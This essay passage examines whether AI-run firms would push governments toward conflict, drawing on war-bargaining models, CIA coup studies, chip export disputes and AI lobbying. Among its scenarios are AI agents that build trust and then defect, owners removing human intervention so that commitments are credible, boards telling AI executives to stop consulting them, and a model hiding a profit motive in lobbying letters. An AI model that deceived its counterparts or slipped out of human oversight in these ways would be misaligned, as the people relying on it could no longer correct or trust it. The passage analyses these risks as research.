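The firm's share of the losses matters just as much. If it bore 20% of them, it would lose 6 and gain 6, so it would no longer profit from the war. Its bias would then be 1.5, the same threshold as for a leader. With these numbers, a firm stops wanting war once its share of the losses reaches two thirds of its share of the spoils. Making firms pay for the damage could therefore work even where they can buy ministers cheaply. A bailout has the opposite effect, as when Parliament rescued the East India Company and moved some of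 the cost of the company's conduct onto the public.

Now suppose South offers North's treasury 10 to keep the peace. If North fought, it would give up that 10 and lose another 10 in the war, so its government would demand 20λ. The firm could then succeed only if λ were below 0.27. The offer makes war less likely, but the firm receives none of it and still has 5.4 to gain from fighting. If South instead gave the firm a contract worth slightly more than 5.4, the firm would prefer peace, and South would save more than 4. But the contract would also reward the firm for pressing for war.

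North's government could solve the problem itself by passing part of South's payment to the firm, or by giving it a subsidy. Davis's *War as a Redistributive Problem* models a government that bargains with a foreign state and then moves wealth between the people who gain from war and those who gain from peace. In the model, war never happens if moving wealth costs nothing and neither side has private information. Even a government that cares a hundred times more about the people who gain from war does better by settling and paying them off, because a settlement leaves more wealth to share.

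War becomes possible when some of the money is lost in the transfer to those who would gain from war. In Davis's numerical example, the government gives these beneficiaries three times the normal weight, but only 30% of what it takes from others reaches them, so it chooses war. The loss can represent administrative costs, the economic damage done by taxes, or public anger at ministers paying off a defence contractor.

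This is a serious objection to the story of the firm that buys a war. In the hypothetical case, the war costs everyone else in North 15.4 and brings the firm 5.4. A subsidy would be cheaper for them if more than about 35% of the money reached the firm. Modern governments have contracts, tax breaks and grants that should easily meet that standard. A firm's interest in conflict should therefore lead to conflict only when compensation is unusually difficult. Voters might reject a handout to a firm but accept its profits from a campaign in the name of national security. Or the firm might want something that its own government can't supply at any reasonable price.

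Davis illustrates how this can happen with two historical cases, which he says are far from conclusive. The Navigation Acts, Britain's rules for colonial trade, cost the American colonists only about 0.6% of their income, but the burden of British policy fell heavily on tobacco planters and merchants. The Tea Act then gave the East India Company a monopoly that threatened colonial smugglers. The colonies had few taxes or spending programmes through which to compensate these influential groups, and Davis thinks this helped bring about the Revolutionary War. In the second case, the United States borrowed to pay for the Iraq War, which moved much of the cost to future taxpayers, who had no say.

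### What companies have gained from state force

The best evidence that companies profit when their government uses force comes from the Cold War. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (2011), Dube, Kaplan and Naidu studied five covert attempts by the United States and its allies to remove the governments of Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. They chose cases where the targeted government had taken property from a publicly traded foreign company and the planning documents are now public.

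"Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information" examines how companies' share prices moved after 22 secret events, mostly decisions to approve, fund or cancel an operation. After an authorisation, the shares of a company that had lost all its assets to the foreign government rose by an estimated 9.4% over four days and more than 13% over 16 days, excluding general market movements. Similar companies in the same industries showed no such rise. The public knew nothing of these decisions, so the rise suggests that word of them had leaked.

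The companies had on average lost assets worth only 17.9% of their market value, so their shares typically rose about 1.6% over four days. Shares did not react to the Cuban decisions. Newspapers had reported so much about American plans against Cuba that secret approvals may not have been news, or traders may have expected the operations to fail.

Dube and colleagues also describe close ties between companies and coup planners. Allen Dulles, who directed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) during the Guatemalan coup, had sat on the board of the United Fruit Company, which had lost land in Guatemala. The telecommunications firm ITT offered the CIA $1 million to overthrow Chile's government. Companies could use these contacts to influence policy, and the share prices show that they had a financial reason to do so.

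These findings do not show that the companies caused the coups. Dube and his co-authors could not tell who bought the shares, or whether the companies' interests mattered more to American officials than ideology or rivalry with the Soviet Union. An investor who heard about a coup planned for purely strategic reasons would have bought the same shares. The sample also includes only governments that the CIA tried to remove, so it cannot show how often companies that had lost property asked for help and were refused.

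A broader study, *Commercial Imperialism?* (Berger, Easterly and colleagues, 2013), examined trade in 166 countries from 1947 to 1989. In 51 of them, the CIA at some point installed a leader or helped one stay in power. During the years of intervention, a country's imports from the United States were about 29% higher than they would otherwise have been. Its total imports did not change, so American goods replaced those of other countries. Its exports to the United States did not rise either.

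The increase was largest in industries where American firms were relatively uncompetitive. Lower trade costs are therefore an unlikely explanation, since they should have helped America's strongest exporters most. Berger and colleagues trace the extra sales to purchases by the foreign governments. American aid and loans can explain at most 16% of the effect. The estimate falls to about 9%, and loses statistical significance, when the comparison covers only the years in which interventions began or ended. The team had expected this method to understate the effect, because the CIA was active for only part of those years.

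Berger and his co-authors think lobbying by American firms most likely explains the pattern, but they say they could not identify its exact cause. The firms may have pressed for the interventions, or they may have waited until Washington had intervened for its own reasons and then asked it to use its new influence on their behalf. A leader who owed his position to the CIA might also have bought American goods without being asked.

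Neither study tried to measure whether the United States as a whole lost by the interventions. Together they support the half of the hypothetical example that concerns the firm's share of the spoils. They don't show how much of the losses the firms bore or what λ was in Washington.

### What AI management might change

Nobody has tested how an AI-run firm would behave in this position, so the following is inference from the models. AI management could change three factors in those models: the share of losses the firm bears, how far ahead its managers look, and whether it can make binding deals.

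Human executives share in their country's losses from a war even when their company profits, because they pay taxes and may have children in the army. An AI manager has no such stake, and unless its owners instruct it otherwise, it may count only the losses that appear in the company's accounts. A firm with few employees also has fewer people to lose. But an AI-run enterprise may depend on data centres that it can't move and that an enemy could attack, which would raise its share of the losses. Which effect is larger will vary by firm. Under limited liability, a company with few assets can also go bankrupt and leave other people to bear the rest of the damage.

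The effect of a longer time horizon depends on when the gains and losses arrive. Suppose the hypothetical firm loses 0.6 at once but waits five years for its spoils of 6. A manager who discounts the future by 20% a year values those spoils at about 2.4 today, so the war is worth about 1.8. The war is worth about 4.8 to a manager who discounts by 2% a year, who could therefore pay the government over twice as much. But a more patient manager would be more inclined towards peace if the spoils came quickly and the losses, such as foreign customers who never returned, came later. Jackson and Morelli add that patience makes promises more credible, because a party that expects many future deals has a reputation to protect.

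*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) explains that researchers can measure a model's patience by making it choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The paper cautions that formulas for human impatience may not fit AI systems, and that researchers need to check whether a model's preferences are stable across contexts. People tend to favour the present, and according to *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), it isn't yet clear how far AI assistants do the same. It is therefore too early to assume that AI managers are more patient or more short-sighted than human ones.

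The ability to make binding deals could matter most, since both Fearon's and Jackson and Morelli's arguments depend on it. A human negotiator can't prove an intention to keep a promise. Computer programs might come closer, because each side could inspect the other's code before agreeing. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes experiments in which large language models, the AI systems behind most current agents, wrote programs to play simple games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they both cooperated. Each program could read its opponent's code, and the models wrote programs that analysed that code and adapted to it.

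Companies might extend the idea to their own rules. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) lists company bylaws among the things that could serve as commitments, along with software and an AI model's numerical weights. The classical theory assumes that each side can see all of the other's program, but rival firms would rarely allow that. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work in which outcomes were unstable even under full transparency, and experiments in which language models behaved both cooperatively and deceptively.

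An owner may commit to fair dealing, but as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, whether the firm deals fairly depends on how its AI agent interprets that commitment when it acts. An agent might build up trust over many small transactions and break it when the stakes are highest. Deals between firms also would not bind their governments. And if two AI-run firms did keep a bargain to share a market rather than fight over it, their customers might pay higher prices.

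Firms can also use binding commitments to make threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that an AI agent's commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives owners a reason to hand over control. It also warns of a commitment race, in which rivals bind themselves to incompatible courses. In Jackson and Morelli's example, a leader with a bias of 3 wins a payment of 10 from an unbiased neighbour. A firm could seek the same advantage by irrevocably instructing its AI managers to press for conflict unless a foreign rival gave way. If the rival had already issued the same instruction, neither firm could back down, and each would keep pushing its government towards conflict.

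## Which firms would want conflict over chips, energy and markets, and which would want peace?

Whether a company would press its government towards conflict depends partly on what it needs and where it buys and sells. Almost any AI-run company would need compute, but firms that need the same chips can want opposite things from the state. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 over chips and AI models show how human-led companies divide. Conflict in these disputes mostly means trade restrictions, which might make war more or less likely.

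### Why an AI-run firm would want compute

An AI agent that runs a vending machine and one that searches for new drugs both need money and energy, and neither can run without compute. Whatever an agent's goal, it needs resources to reach it, which Arbel and colleagues, who proposed the A-corp, call the resource constraint thesis. A person can eat only so much, but an AI agent with more compute can run more copies of itself, reason for longer and use more memory. To seek resources, an agent only has to recognise that it will fail without them, even if it has no fear of being switched off.

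Arbel and his co-authors count legal permissions as resources too, since many activities require a licence or a right over land. The same reasoning applies to export licences and grid connections, which they don't discuss. Even a firm with no political aims would have reason to seek favours from a government that controlled its access to chips.

They also expect competition to eliminate badly run A-corps. If an AI manager hands control to agents with different goals, the company will waste its assets, run out of compute and stop operating. The companies that survive will guard their resources and pursue consistent goals. That doesn't make them aggressive, because a costly quarrel with a foreign rival or a large award of damages can ruin a company as surely as bad management can.

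A firm can also need compute without wanting ever more of it. An agent that runs a café would gain little from ten thousand extra chips, and a firm that seeks profit will stop buying when another chip costs more than it earns. Most firms can rent what they need. Under the thesis, a firm has a strong reason to involve its government only when money alone won't buy enough compute.

### The production web

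In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a darker story about competition. Companies adopt software that advises their managers and then replaces them, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show the harm required for a competition-law case. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the web uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

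Critch tells the story several ways. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract those companies and enjoy a boom. Stricter countries must then follow or lose influence. Because competitive pressure drives every version, Critch doubts that correcting or shutting down any one AI system or company would be enough.

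Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that automation can't explain the harm by itself. A firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate fully, join the same trading network and produce as efficiently as it could. But it would spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted, including the oxygen they need to survive. Its AI chief executive would also warn the board if it saw disaster coming.

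Critch answered that boards might order their AI executives to stop consulting them, because a rival whose AI didn't consult its board could move faster. Every board might want the others to slow down, but none would want to do so alone. He saw this as a bargaining failure between companies that could happen even if each AI followed its instructions closely.

The two men disagree less than it first appears, because both think the outcome depends on whether the parties can strike a deal. Christiano added that competition between automated economies would most obviously do harm through insecure property rights, a race into space, or war between blocs that save and invest at different rates. He wanted more thought about treaties that could prevent such wars. On either view, a firm's customers, suppliers and competitors are a better guide to whether it would want conflict than how far it has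 automated.

### What is scarce, and who controls it

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. The chips also depend on high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, the step that assembles them with their memory. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that suppliers of both have struggled to meet demand. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expected that figure to rise by 75% in 2026, which would take it past $700 billion.

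AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the world's available memory capacity, according to an estimate by the market researcher IDC, reported by Android Authority in December 2026. Electricity is also tight. The IEA estimated that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and in November 2026 it projected that they would use 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies. It listed grid connection delays among the limits on growth.

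Governments control some of these bottlenecks more directly than others. They can't end a memory shortage quickly, because factories take years to build. Grid connections depend on utilities, regulators and planning authorities, which are usually domestic, so a firm short of electricity can lobby at home without harming another country.

Chips are more likely to set states against each other, because one government's export rules affect how many chips another country can buy. In 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips to China. In December 2025 President Donald Trump agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds.

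The US government tightened the rules again on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, or to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said that, for security reasons, Chinese firms should not be able to get round the limits on shipments by using the chips remotely. But the requirement for the five countries exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, so the rule also gives American companies an advantage over others that want to build data centres in those countries.

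### Who would want what

The table groups firms by commercial position. Their preferences are inferences from what each would gain or lose, and a company may appear in several rows.

| The firm's position | Trade restrictions | War | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells to the rival country | Opposes them, because it would lose customers | Opposes it | Nvidia in China |
| Competes with the rival country's firms | May want them, to weaken competitors or keep more chips at home | Opposes it if it would lose more than it gained | American developers of paid AI models; the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, which gains when Nvidia can't sell in China |
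| Uses the rival country's products | Opposes them, because its costs would rise | Opposes it | American companies that use Chinese AI models |
| Depends on factories in a contested place | Fears disruption, but may want subsidies for factories at home | Strongly opposes it, but may want military protection | Companies whose chips come from Taiwan |
| Sells compute to governments that want their own | Gains if rivalry makes governments buy more, loses if it can't deliver | Opposes it if it would cut off supplies | Nvidia's "sovereign AI" business |

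Taiwan, which China claims, makes most of the world's advanced chips. A company that depends on those factories has good reason to fear a war there. Yet it might ask its government for a stronger naval presence or a formal promise to defend the island, and Beijing could take either as preparation for war. If the company asked for subsidised factories at home instead, it would gradually have less to lose from a war over Taiwan.

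Companies that sell sovereign AI, meaning AI systems that a country can treat as its own, do well when governments are afraid of falling behind each other, but they don't need those governments to fight. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare these companies with twentieth-century American and British oil companies in the Middle East. They set a 1942 map on which Esso called oil's role in transport "key to victory" beside a map of national AI projects from a 2024 Nvidia presentation to investors. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, since the oil companies came to buy a resource and AI companies claim to supply one.

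Governments can also gain from their relationship with AI companies. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, describe cases in which AI companies and states strengthen each other, and reject the idea that the two are always fighting over a fixed amount of power. If a ministry and a chip seller both benefit from a sense of national urgency, neither has much reason to reduce it.

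### The dispute over selling chips to China

Nvidia has campaigned for years to sell advanced chips in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry, and that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. He accepts that national security requires some limits on sales. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) also reports Nvidia's commercial reason for wanting access. In 2025 Huang complained to investors that China's AI market, which he valued at $50 billion, was "effectively closed to U.S. industry".

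Nvidia has a financial interest in selling chips to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for those sales for years.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that companies renting out its chips would have to check who was using them and where. It also said it would support congressional efforts to limit chip transfers, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). A company that opposes restrictions may help write milder ones when it faces the threat of stricter ones.

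Anthropic, by contrast, wants stricter controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in a September 2026 essay, as *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026) reports. His stated reason was that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He believed the controls could significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years, when he thought AI would matter most to geopolitics. He also wrote that any worldwide effort to pace AI development would need China's cooperation.

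China's foreign ministry replied that countries should work together on AI and avoid confrontation. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quoted a technology commentator, Xiang Ligang, who called Amodei's argument hostile and groundless. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with its own side to defend, but Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the curbs, because Chinese developers compete with it and need chips to do so. American buyers may also find chips easier to get if fewer go abroad. Washington made adequate supply at home one of its conditions for approving the H200 sales.

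Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, reported that Anthropic was leaving the Information Technology Industry Council, a Washington trade association, because of the dispute over chips. A government that hears opposite advice from two important AI companies can't just follow "the industry", which gives it some protection against both companies.

Each company's view of national security matches its commercial interest, but that doesn't make either view wrong. Both predictions may even be right, since a ban could slow Chinese AI for a few years, as Amodei expects, and leave China with a stronger chip industry afterwards, as Huang expects. Whether to impose a ban would then depend on whether those few years matter more than the period after them.

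A company's position would be more revealing if holding it cost the company money, and Anthropic offers a partial test. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Three months later Amodei was still asking for tighter controls on chips. This is only weak evidence that he would put security before profit, because chip controls mainly hurt chipmakers and Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

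Export controls also directly cost sellers money, which gives them a reason to resist or evade enforcement. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip trade. They cite, among other evidence, that China records 75 times more imports of Taiwanese servers, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Shipping through a third country such as Malaysia can explain the gap. The servers' high average price suggests that many contain AI chips, although the trade category also covers ordinary servers. Nvidia's CEO, Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China (Xinhua, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply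 fully" with U.S. policy*, 2026).

### The dispute over Chinese models

The argument over Chinese AI models involves a different set of companies. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models, and then made it open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of "distillation", or training their models on the output of Anthropic's models, in breach of its rules. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) notes that distillation is fairly common in the industry. The Trump administration nevertheless called large-scale Chinese distillation adversarial and threatened sanctions.

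American supporters of open models accused Anthropic of pushing the administration towards closed ones. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*, reported that Amodei denied the company had lobbied for a ban. A company that charges for its models stands to gain if a free competitor disappears. It also has a fair complaint if that competitor copied its work, so here too the commercial motive doesn't show whether its position is right.

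On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open models a security risk. According to The Record, they warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. They cited adopters including Airbnb and DoorDash, which like the Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

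Those companies have a stake in continued trade with China, but a smaller one than Nvidia's. They can keep using a model they have already downloaded, and could switch to an American one at some cost, so they may complain about a restriction without spending much to stop it. An AI-run company whose managers ran on a Chinese model would have more to lose, since a ban could force it to replace the system that made its decisions.

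### Would supply chains make AI firms a lobby for peace?

The strongest objection to the idea that AI firms would want conflict is that war would cut them off from what they need. Chips made in Taiwan go into data centres around the world, and American chipmakers want Chinese customers. If an AI-run enterprise can't function without compute, it should fear a war over chip factories more than almost any other business would.

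Companies have sometimes lobbied successfully for trade. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Morrison Foerster says the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from America's partners. Approval of the H200 sales followed lobbying by Nvidia, but it also followed a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, so it can't be credited to the lobbying alone. The rule of November 2026 shows that such gains can be lost quickly.

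The objection is strongest when a firm earns a lot from the rival country, or buys something there that it can't soon replace, and has influence with its own government. Restrictions weaken all of these conditions. A company that has lost its Chinese customers has no Chinese sales left to protect, and one that has switched to safer suppliers has less reason to care what happens to the old ones. Each restriction can therefore leave fewer companies with a reason to oppose the next.

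A firm that fears war can still want restrictions that make war slightly more likely. Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion would gain $2 billion from a new export ban but would be destroyed by a war. It would still profit on average from the ban if the ban raised the chance of war by less than 2 percentage points.

If the ban raised the chance of war by 1 percentage point, the firm would expect to gain $2 billion from the ban and lose $1 billion from the added risk. But if a war would cost the country $10 trillion, that added risk would cost it $100 billion on average. The firm's expected loss is much smaller because it can't lose more than it is worth. Nobody can measure a 1-point change, so its managers could sincerely believe that the ban was safe. If five firms each obtained a restriction like this, they could together raise the chance of war by 5 points, even though none of them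 wanted a war.

This example assumes that restrictions make war more likely, which is uncertain. If Amodei is right about the danger of a Chinese lead, selling the chips could be riskier than restricting them. Dependence can also cause friction. Huang wants Chinese companies to rely on American technology, and Beijing has reason to see that reliance as a weakness it must remove.

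## Could AI-run firms win governments over with lobbying and money?

A firm that wants an export ban imposed or lifted needs officials to act, and the usual legal ways to influence them are lobbying and election spending. AI can already do part of a lobbyist's job. Human-led AI companies spent heavily on American politics in 2026, with poor results at the polls. Conflict here mainly means trade restrictions, but most of the election money went into arguments about domestic regulation.

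### What lobbyists provide

Lobbying depends partly on access. Officials have little time, and lobbyists, many of them former officials, know who will decide a question and how to get a meeting. Lobbying also saves officials work. A few people in a congressional office may cover technology along with several other subjects, so a company can help them by explaining how chips are made or drafting an amendment. The help may be accurate, but the company has a stake in what the office decides.

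In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few who each gain a lot organise more easily than many who each lose a little. Suppose a rule would bring one firm $5 million and cost a million people $20 each. The public would lose four times what the firm gained, but hardly anyone would spend a week fighting over $20, and each person could hope that somebody else would. Export restrictions fit this pattern only in part, because they spread small costs over many people but also hurt a few large sellers, such as Nvidia, that can afford to fight back.

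The East India Company had a more direct hold on politicians, because many of them owned shares in it. About 40% of members of Parliament were shareholders, according to the historian William Dalrymple, quoted in Common Dreams. These members had a financial reason to favour the company even without a bribe. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving towards selling shares to the public. An AI-run company with listed shares could also have legislators among its owners.

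### How much of the job can AI do?

A lobbyist first has to find the bills that matter to a client. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) gave an OpenAI model summaries of bills in Congress and companies' descriptions of their own businesses, then asked whether each bill was relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases. Answering "no" every time would have scored 70.9%, and the model's immediate predecessor scored only 52.2%. These results are dated, since Nay had to shorten some of the official summaries to fit them into the model, while current models can read a whole bill.

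Nay's model also drafted letters asking sponsors to amend their bills. Its first letter for Alkermes, a drug company, praised a plan to let the government negotiate drug prices, which the company's own lobbyist would have been unlikely to do. Nay then told the model to seek changes that would raise profits but to give broader reasons for them. The next letter asked the government to consider research and marketing costs when it negotiated prices. The model concealed the profit motive because Nay had told it to, but an AI manager with orders to maximise profit could give another AI the same instruction.

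AI can also write public comments in bulk. American agencies usually have to invite comments before they make a rule. In 2019 a student, Max Weiss, submitted 1,001 comments written by a language model on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid health programme. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people who later tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance.

Companies had paid for fake comments even before such models were available. The New York attorney general found that about 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them. The regulator decided in the companies' favour, but its chairman had already proposed that outcome, so the comments may have made no difference. Agencies are also supposed to judge comments by their arguments rather than their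 number.

Letters to individual officials are harder to ignore. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 American state legislators, some written by people and some by an early language model. The reply rate for the AI's emails was less than two percentage points below the rate for those written by people. An AI agent today could use public records of votes, donors and local employers to write a different letter to each of the 535 members of Congress. The experiment measured replies rather than votes, so it doesn't show whether tailored letters would change officials' minds.

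Getting a meeting is harder for an AI than sending letters, because an official who would see a former colleague may not take a call from a company's software. But an AI-run company could hire the former colleague, much as Andon's agents hired a barista. It would then have to pay the going rate for human contacts, even if its letters cost very little.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as explaining that policymakers had wanted to know what Anthropic's proposals would look like as a bill, so the company put them into legislative language and shared them with a few congressional offices.

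*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill would also override some state AI laws. Outside evaluators would check the models, and the developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

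Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators would need no licence under Anthropic's draft. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft also directed the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that it did not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

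Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research. He sees it as the work of a company seeking protection after the executive branch targeted it. The government did put export controls on one of Anthropic's models in June, and a court hearing is a normal defence against arbitrary officials. But the same protection would cover every other developer, including reckless ones.

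Within four days of the leak, Anthropic had promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Outside critics could study the text at that stage only because it leaked, since American lobbying reports list sums and subjects but not the drafts that companies hand over. An AI-run firm could write a separate draft for each member's office, adapted to that member's concerns, and revise them all overnight. Opponents would find so many versions harder to answer, though each extra version would increase the chance of a leak.

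### What the companies spent in 2026

Spending on registered lobbying grew quickly from a low base. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same three months (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). These are tiny sums for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, each valued at close to $1 trillion. If a company can already afford far more lobbying than it buys, something other than cost must be limiting it, so using AI to make lobbying cheaper may not change much.

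More of the money went into elections, mostly through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors.

Leading the Future, the largest network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, both groups support some safeguards and differ most on how far federal law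 should replace state law.

They fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and was running for Congress. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June despite Public First's larger spending. Leading the Future had helped to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

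Calvin, of Encode, doubted that the industry's money had decided even that much. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he said Leading the Future had not celebrated the result, probably because it knew it wasn't responsible. The same month, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah state Senate after attacking AI money in his campaign.

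After the primaries, the networks largely avoided close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In the same election, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

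This does not prove that the money was wasted, because Democrats won so widely that many of the Republicans backed by AI money would have lost anyway. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats, which did little to change who won but may have earned the gratitude of people who were about to hold office.

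Money can also sway politicians through fear. The columnist Gautam Mukunda argues in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026) that every American politician now knows the industry will spend millions against someone it dislikes. Hashim expects the opposite effect, because members of Congress have seen the threat fail. He now thinks a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act is likely in early 2027, nearly the reverse of what Leading the Future paid for.

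Companies may do better where voters are not involved. Campaign Legal Center says the industry's donations to President Trump's inauguration and other causes brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. That is an advocacy group's judgement, and it is hard to separate the effect of donations from the effect of the companies' arguments. The same difficulty applies to the approval of Nvidia's chip sales to China.

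The biggest lobbying budget does not explain who wins on exports either. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more on federal lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026. In November the government tightened controls on chip exports, as Anthropic had urged, but it gave its own security reasons. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they grow, but classes their political influence as reversible, unlike the release of a dangerous model.

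### Would American rules reach an AI-run firm?

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot stop companies from spending their own money on elections independently of candidates. Companies still may not give money directly to federal candidates. The Court reasoned that voters benefit from hearing political speech whoever pays for it, and that companies are associations of citizens. An AI-run company could use both arguments if it had human shareholders, but only the first if it had none. The Court did not have to consider a company whose spending no human had chosen.

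Foreign citizens and foreign companies may not spend money on American elections. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, also bars them from taking part in anyone else's decision to spend. The American subsidiary of a foreign company can therefore pay for election advertising only with money earned in the United States, and only if American citizens or permanent residents make the spending decision.

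This rule assumes that the decision-maker has a nationality, which software does not. A foreign parent company might tell the AI running its American subsidiary to protect the firm's access to chips, and a year later the AI might pay for advertisements against a senator who wants tighter export controls. The FEC could argue that the parent took part indirectly by writing the instruction. The parent could reply that it had never mentioned an election.

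Lobbying law has a similar gap. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an individual who is paid to contact officials more than once and who spends at least a fifth of their time for the client on lobbying. A company with lobbyists on its own staff must register once its spending passes a threshold. If an AI system wrote and sent every message, the company might employ nobody who met the definition, however much it lobbied. In 2023, Nay asked how disclosure law should change to deal with AI lobbying.

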